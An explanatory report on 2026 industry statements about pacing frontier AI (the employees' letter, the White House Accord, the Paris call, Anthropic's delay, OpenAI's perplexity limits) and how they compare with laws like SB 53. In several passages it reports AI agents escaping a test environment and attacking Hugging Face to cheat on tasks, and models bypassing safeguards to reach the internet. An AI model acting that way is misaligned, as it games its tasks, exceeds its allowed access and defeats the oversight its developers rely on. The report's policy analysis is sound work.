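# Joint industry statements on pacing frontier AI development and how they stand next to binding regulation

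## What is a joint industry statement on pacing, and why would rivals make one?

In a joint industry statement on pacing, rival AI developers or their employees together call for limits on how fast the most capable AI systems improve, or promise measures to limit that speed. Several appeared in 2026, from companies that otherwise compete for the same customers, engineers and investors. The statements are voluntary, but governments have passed or are drafting binding rules for the same companies. Developers, officials and critics disagree about whether the statements will help lead to those rules or delay them.

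The companies are mostly frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The American ones mentioned most often are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). People use the term "frontier developer" loosely in public debate, but some statutes define it technically. California's SB 53, for instance, sets the threshold at training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

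Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability advances, through delays, waiting periods or conditions that developers must meet before going further. A pause is the extreme case, in which work on more capable models stops for a time. A ban goes further and makes the work unlawful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that set off much of the autumn's discussion, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the industry's preference for pacing to a kind of fatalism. On this view, somebody will build the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most anyone can do is slow development while safeguards catch up.

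Not everyone who worries about speed accepts this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the year or two Amodei has in mind. The two words also overlap in practice. When Anthropic postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks, Amodei called it a delay, while StanislavKrym's LessWrong post reporting the news, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), called it a pause. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued throughout, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

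A joint statement, strictly speaking, is one text that several developers or their staff sign together. The clearest example is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request to the US government signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. On 12 September, by contrast, rivals made parallel statements, which were similar but separate. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m. Altman promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, Musk made no commitment, and Hassabis said that the details still needed working through. With parallel statements, four companies can all favour "slowing down" and each mean something different. A common text at least settles the wording,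 although wording that everybody will sign may have rather little substance.

### Why a developer wants its rivals to slow down too

A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to those that don't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, OpenAI writes that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at "a real competitive cost". In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are usually a few months apart at most and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year, so six weeks is a sizeable part of a lead.

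Martin likens the companies' view of their position to a prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of two parties who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A worked example shows how this happens, using invented numbers, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose companies A and B each choose to pace or race. If both pace, each earns 10. A company that races while the other paces takes 4 from its rival in customers, staff and investment. Each company that races also adds 3 to both its own and its rival's expected losses from an accident or a public backlash against the industry.

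| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| **A races** | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B paces, A gets 11 by racing and 10 by pacing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. A therefore does one point better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 4, even though each would get 10 if both paced. This happens because a racing company gets the whole gain from its lead (4) but bears only its own share of the added danger (3), while its rival bears the rest. A company does better by racing as long as its gain exceeds its own share of the harm.

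If A and B promise each other to pace but nobody checks, the payoffs in the table don't change. A still does better by racing, whether it expects B to keep its promise (11 against 10) or break it (4 against 3). B can work this out, so it has little reason to trust A.

A penalty can make pacing the better choice, but only if somebody can detect a breach. If p is the chance of detection and F is the cost to a company that gets caught, whether in fines or lost business, racing brings in p × F less on average. Pacing becomes the better choice once p × F is greater than 1. With a penalty of 5, the chance of detection has to be over 20%, and with a penalty of 2, it has to be over 50%.

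Checking can also help without any formal penalty if the rivals deal with each other over a long period. Suppose that evaluators expose A's breach after one quarter and B then starts racing as well. A gets 11 instead of 10 for one quarter, then 4 instead of 10 in every later quarter, so the breach is a bad trade. That changes if the head start from that one quarter lasts, for example because the better model speeds up work on its successor, which is the development that worries Amodei most. Verification that is fast enough for a slow-moving industry may therefore come too late in this one.

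Amodei therefore emphasizes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. He calls them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. OpenAI has a complementary idea, a shared measure of progress, and has begun to publish its models' perplexity over time so that outsiders can follow its progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, UA.News reports, so comparisons between companies are unreliable for now.

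The prisoner's dilemma may not be the right model. OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic delayed its training run without waiting for anyone, although under the payoffs in the table neither should have done so. One possible explanation is that a company's estimate of its own exposure can jump, for example after an incident in its own systems. If the harm rises from 3 to 5, pacing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made the point more bluntly when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without the government. If they didn't, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by leading firms to shape rules in their own favour. His argument is reasonable for short delays that set a company back little, but weaker for a slowdown of a year or more, where a lone company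 could lose its whole lead.

If customers and officials turned against a company that raced alone, its payoff might fall from 11 to 9. Each company would then prefer to pace if the other paces (10 against 9) and to race if the other races (4 against 3). Doubt about the other's intentions would be the obstacle to pacing, and a believable joint statement could help reduce it, even without inspectors. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that it helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. The commercial pressures, however, look more like the original table. Martin noted in September that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that market pressure worked against restraint even if their leaders were sincere.

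Considering only two companies leaves out Chinese developers, who have not joined any of these efforts. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows before Chinese projects that keep their pace overtake them. Lifland draws the opposite lesson from the same short lead, arguing that an international agreement is probably necessary because a domestic slowdown cannot last long enough.

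Rivals may have motives besides safety. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Amodei's reason for acting before legislation, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that laws take time and AI is moving quickly. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, notes that Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and that the shares rose about 7% that morning. The post concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so little can be inferred from the rise.

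### Which instruments can hold a company to its word?

Voluntary promises and laws sit at the two ends of a range. The table sets out five instruments in rising order of legal force.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-company promise | The company | The company, or evaluators it invites in | Criticism and lost trust |
| Joint statement | The signatories, sometimes with a government | Often nobody; signatories may agree to hire auditors | Criticism; rivals may drop their own promises |
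| Standards set by an industry body | A body that its members run | The body, or auditors it approves | Loss of membership or certification; fines where members have agreed to them or a statute allows them |
| Code of practice recognised by law | Experts, companies and officials, through a process laid down in law | The regulator | The company must show compliance some other way; any fine comes from the law behind the code |
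| Statute | The legislature, often leaving details to an agency | A regulator, prosecutor or court | Fines or court orders, and in some laws a bar on release |

Anthropic's six-week delay belongs in the top row. A post on techtrenches.dev complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, so the company's own documents are the only source for the delay. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the law can indirectly reach a voluntary promise.

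The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a joint industry statement that a government also signed. Its signatories agree to have outside auditors or evaluators, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path toward self-regulation because the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and polices rules for its members, would be a real improvement on the accord, particularly if it had statutory powers. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, has such powers and can fine or expel its members.

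The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example of the fourth row. A developer can decline to sign it, but the AI Act behind it still applies. SB 53 is a statute, and California's attorney general can sue over breaches.

Legal force and strictness are often confused. SB 53 is law, but it mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and it does not require them to slow down. Anthropic's promise has almost no legal force, yet it did postpone a training run. Joint statements can also include stricter commitments than any legislature has passed, which is a good part of their appeal, but they are harder to enforce. Antitrust law may also restrict what rivals can agree among themselves, a limit that a company acting alone does not face.

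### From the 2023 commitments to December 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments on safety testing and security, and sixteen companies made further commitments around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two developments in the summer of 2026 then made the speed of AI development central to the debate. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Over roughly the same period, according to Amodei, AI progress sped up sharply because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The employees' statement appeared in July. The four executives' parallel statements followed on 12 September, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that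 AI could kill everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign. On 30 November Amodei outlined principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits within hours. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the Accord's signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. The next day, news emerged of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that grew out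 of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories.

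## What do the joint statements of 2026 commit their signatories to?

Three of the year's main statements are joint texts in the strict sense: the employees' letter of July, the White House Accord of September and the Paris call of November. Their signatories ask governments to act, or promise to monitor, test, audit and report. None of the published terms requires anyone to develop AI more slowly. Only Anthropic made promises that specified a number of days or weeks, in the second of two rounds of parallel statements.

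### The employees' request

The employees' only request in *Pacing the Frontier* is that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately pace automated AI development. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society "may need the option to buy time".

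The signatories ask for tools to slow down AI development, but leave open whether anyone should use them. According to Fortune (2026), the tools could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The request covers only automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

The signatories promise nothing themselves. Most of them couldn't, since an engineer can't commit an employer, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. But some signatories do have a say in how fast their companies move, including Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. OpenAI also responded as a company. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it believes AI development may at some future point accelerate so much that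 the world will need to pace it. Altman was about as tentative on a podcast that month, saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Several signatories wanted to go further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and Schulman wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The letter includes neither demand, which probably helps explain why more than a thousand people from competing companies signed it.

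The request is modest but can still be worth making. thezvi argues that pacing will take cooperation between companies and eventually between governments, and that without preparation they will either fail to coordinate or have to do so by much worse means. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since turned the idea into specific recommendations. It wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them. The employees did not sign up to these proposals.

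### The September exchange

Amodei wrote in September, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The plan that followed has three steps, only one of which a company can take alone.

That step is to let in embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* says they would assess whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine models' alignment (the degree to which they behave as their developers intend) during training. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

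The next step is for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with governments involved where necessary. This step does address the speed of development, but one company cannot carry it out alone. The last step needs governments, as democratic states would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where feasible. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that Amodei recognises how hard it would be to verify that those states kept their word. The early signs were poor, as Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

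Of the three rivals who endorsed the plan, only Altman matched the promise on evaluators, as Alberto notes. Musk's endorsement was also narrower than "Dario is right" suggests. He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose to keep new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reports. A company that did this would release models more slowly without slowing its research. That might protect the public from misuse, but the company could still use its unreleased models to build better ones.

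The September exchange therefore produced two commitments to inspection and none to a slower pace. Anthropic has at least begun to act on its commitment. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Such a review doesn't require the permanent desks and badges of Amodei's plan, but it produced a finding that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the difference.

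### The Accord and its December deadlines

The Accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI.

The companies promise four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

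- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
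- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports of the internal team and the outside auditor and see that the company deals with what they find.

The promise about hacking followed a summer in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed tests where their models reached systems they weren't supposed to.

If the outside auditor's job is to say whether a company's controls operate as intended, a company with twenty demanding controls and one with three weak ones can both pass. The Accord has no technical standards to rule this out. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal commentary, also finds no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification. Trump called the document "morally binding". Mondaq still sees some value in it because six large companies have endorsed the principle that management should not be the only judge of its own controls.

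Common standards could fill the gap, and the companies agree to meet regularly to establish "standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". They also concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Neither clause has a date. The law may also limit what rival companies can agree on at these meetings.

On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for some of the promises, some firmer than others. According to CNA (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing controls on alignment and on unexpected access to technical systems. In the White House's words, they "committed" to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The wording is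 weakest for the board committee, which each company "will aim" to have meet by 31 January to review compliance.

A company could meet all these deadlines without finishing an audit. It has to hire an auditor in December, a month before the minimum standards for controls are due, so the auditor may have little to measure against at first. A company can also announce a process for implementing controls before any are in place. The minimum standards are "internal", which suggests that each company writes its own. Still, the deadlines improve on the September text, because by February anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor and the date of its board meeting.

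No clause of the Accord limits the pace of development. The promise to remedy problems comes closest, because a company that found a serious fault during training might have to stop to fix it. The signatories do not say they would stop, and they set no level of risk at which training or release has to wait. A company could comply fully with the Accord and develop its models as fast as before, as long as it monitored them closely.

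### The Paris call

The Paris call for AI safety and security came out of a partly virtual meeting that Emmanuel Macron convened on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report based on a Canadian government announcement, lists six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

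BetaKit notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Nvidia and xAI did not sign either, so only two of the Accord's six companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, joined both texts. Some signatories are not competing to build frontier AI. Synthesia, for example, makes video-generation software.

Japan, the United Kingdom, Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but do not appear among the signatories, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports. The call remains open to new signatories.

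ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that governments, developers and researchers undertake to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models. The framework covers malicious use, particularly in cyberattacks and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers will make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, and will tell the public about the models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

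The signatories undertake to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. They commit only to studying whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. The governments have duties of their own, which is unusual among the year's statements. They plan secure channels for whistleblowers and undertake to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

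Reports of the shutdown clause differ. BetaKit writes that the firms have committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong. ABC Color reports that developers undertake to establish mechanisms for interrupting their systems' operation, and Libnanews describes the clause similarly. Establishing a shutdown mechanism is a weaker commitment than promising to use it. The weaker reading seems more likely, since ABC Color and Libnanews both draw on the French presidency's communiqué. Even on the stronger reading, a company would have to shut down a system that had gone wrong but could still train a more capable one.

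The communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews. The Paris call is broader than the Accord because its signatories agree to publish results and to warn one another. It is also vaguer about timing, and most of the companies that would matter for pacing have not joined.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's commitments of 30 November are of a different kind and include delaying pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if he is dissatisfied with progress on safety and security in January. According to Amodei in Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the delay has already freed staff for security and monitoring work, and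 they have found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. That figure is hard to assess without knowing how serious the issues were.

The other measure is a 14-day wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait that long before using it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. He recommends a statutory wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. He calls Anthropic's shorter wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

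If each new model helps build the next one, and work on the next one can't begin until such a wait is over, the slowdown depends on how long the wait is relative to the time it takes to build a model. If building a model takes 120 days (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 134 days and cut the number of generations a year by about 10%. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, would lengthen the cycle to 195 days and cut the number by about 38%.

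If automation shortens the building time to 10 days, a 14-day wait makes each cycle 24 days long and cuts the number of generations by more than half. Even if building took no time, a company could complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, and about four to six with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait has little effect at today's speed, but its effect grows as progress accelerates. This fits Amodei's reasoning that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

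These calculations overstate the effect in one respect, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for capabilities research during the wait, so work on the successor need not stop. If the new model is only slightly better than the old one, the company loses very little. Anthropic also presumably decides which models count as advancing the frontier, since the wait is its own measure.

Global News reports that the company has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Delaying internal use can slow research, while pausing releases mainly reduces revenue, though that may eventually leave less money for training.

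Amodei still rejects a general halt. In a passage that WPXI quotes, he writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise goes further than any other the developers made in 2026, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders come to believe.

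### OpenAI's proposed limits and the problem of measuring them

OpenAI's proposal from the same day is more ambitious in scope but less specific. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. They reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI thinks the test at the first threshold should be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

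Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They do say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. As with Amodei's promise to stop, only the company would judge whether the condition had been met.

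OpenAI's proposed measure is perplexity. Pachocki argued for it on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

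A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that the tokens that actually came next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. The model's log-perplexity is then

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gave 80% to one correct token and 20% to the next would score about 0.92 over the two. Lower scores mean better predictions.

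Small drops in log-perplexity have accompanied very large changes in what OpenAI's models can do. Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is customary, the typical probability a model gives the correct token rises from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76 and about 50% at 0.69.

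Perplexity is a useful measure because it has a continuous record, while models outgrow ordinary tests. A benchmark that separated GPT-2 from GPT-3 is of little use today. Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus makes this point in a comment quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

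Perplexity has serious problems, though, as the basis for a limit that binds rivals, partly because companies' scores are hard to compare. The score is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If a model's values of −ln p for a passage add up to 91, dividing the passage into 100 tokens gives a log-perplexity of 0.91, which is GPT-4's level. Dividing it into 120 shorter tokens gives 0.76, the level at which OpenAI saw its mathematical breakthroughs, although the model has predicted the same text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but different test texts would still give different scores. OpenAI tests on its own internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce its figures. Microsoft's AI chief says that the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI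 Safety Limits*. OpenAI accepts the difficulty and hopes that developers who want transparency will find a way to convert one score into another.

A more basic problem is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Developers then train models further, for example to reason step by step, and Pachocki concedes that such reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi reads OpenAI's own graph as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If developers had agreed after GPT-4 on a limit slightly below its score, OpenAI could have developed its reasoning models with hardly any need to stop. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, but on this evidence those evaluations would have to measure much of the gain in capability.

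Limits set at equal intervals of log-perplexity would also allow bigger and bigger jumps in capability as models improve. Text is never perfectly predictable, so log-perplexity can't fall to zero, and nobody knows where its floor is. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will go with larger gains in intelligence. The scale also has no mark for human ability, although Altman and Brockman want limits "relative to people". Someone would have to decide by other means which score corresponds to an acceptable distance from it.

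Companies normally want to report low perplexity. A binding limit that required them to stop at a low score would also give them reason to report a high one, which they could get by choosing a harder test text. Having outside evaluators administer an agreed text would make this more difficult, but no such arrangement exists.

OpenAI has taken one definite step by publishing its scores, even though this helps competitors. When Pachocki made his proposal, Reuters reported no reaction from other laboratories, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Eight days later, Amodei welcomed the metric as a step toward a common measure of capability, Diario TI reports. But OpenAI wants developers to agree on the standards, whereas Amodei wants them set by law.

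### Which promises would slow anyone down?

The table puts the terms side by side.

| Statement and signatories | Addressee | Action promised | Deadline | Checker | Consequence of breach | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*: employees of AI companies | US government | None; a request for pacing tools | None | Nobody | None | None |
| September exchange: Amodei, with Altman matching one step | Other developers, governments | Access for embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | None reported | The evaluators | None stated | None |
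| The Accord: six companies and Trump | The public | Controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee, meetings on standards | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027; the board meeting is only an aim | Auditors that the companies hire | None stated | None |
| Paris call: ten companies, six states, four civil-society groups | Other states and companies | Independent testing, warnings of incidents, means of shutdown | None reported | Independent experts, for testing | None stated | None |
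| Anthropic, 30 November | Lawmakers and the public | Later pre-training; a wait before new models do capabilities research | At least six weeks, to January 2027; 14 days for each new frontier model | Anthropic | None stated | Yes, for Anthropic only |
| OpenAI, November | Other developers | Publication of its perplexity scores | None | Nobody named | None stated | Proposed, without a figure |

A limit on pace is concrete if an observer with access to the company could tell whether it had kept the limit. The company must therefore say what it will refrain from doing and for how long, or until what condition is met. Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait meet this standard, but OpenAI's common limits don't yet, because they lack a figure, a milestone and a verifier.

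OpenAI's pause in September is the best candidate for another concrete limit, but the company's November statement does not promise to pause again under stated conditions. OpenAI paused after an internal model bypassed safeguards to reach the internet, according to Business Standard. The pause may have been a greater sacrifice for OpenAI than a six-week delay will be for Anthropic.

The only concrete limits on pace are promises by a single company, and they bind nobody else. The Accord could change this. In a post that thezvi quotes, Altman suggested that a discussion of perplexity could further the signatories' promise to establish common standards. If the six companies agreed at one of their meetings on a first threshold and on someone to verify it, they would have a joint limit on pace. As of early December, they had announced dates for auditors and board meetings, but not for agreeing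 on such a limit.

The length of Anthropic's wait gives some idea of how far a company will go alone. Global News, carrying a Reuters report, interprets the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic from investors and rivals. Amodei explains the wait as a first experiment. Both explanations can be true, and the commercial one will look weaker if Anthropic lengthens the wait while its rivals have none.

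## How does a joint statement differ from a regulatory filing?

A regulatory filing is a document that a law requires a company to publish or send to an authority. The company writes it, but the law sets what it must cover and when it is due. In the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators explained why they wanted filings. They wrote that the major developers had already started publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. New York's legislators later copied this finding almost word for word.

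American frontier developers owe most of their required filings to states. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a program for the federal government to examine frontier models before release, but it is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### What California makes developers publish and report

SB 53 puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It must also address risks from the company's internal use of its own models, such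 as a model getting around oversight. The company sets its own thresholds and decides what it will do when a model reaches them.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

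When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Every report includes basic details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Many developers already publish a technical document called a system card with new models, and it can serve as the report, so the law mostly requires what they already do.

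Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, which may include models the public has never seen. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule".

Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), but the state may share them with legislators and the governor. The office must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed, and the first is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report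 Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to file or report, makes certain false statements, or breaks its own safety framework. The last of these lets the state enforce rules that the company wrote for itself. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so they face no fine under it for failing to report.

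### New York's shorter deadline and Illinois' auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows SB 53 closely and uses the same definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, but it allows much less time to report. A developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by keeping its internal investigation open. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that, under the state's official guidance, a 24-hour emergency notice to the police does not replace the 72-hour report.

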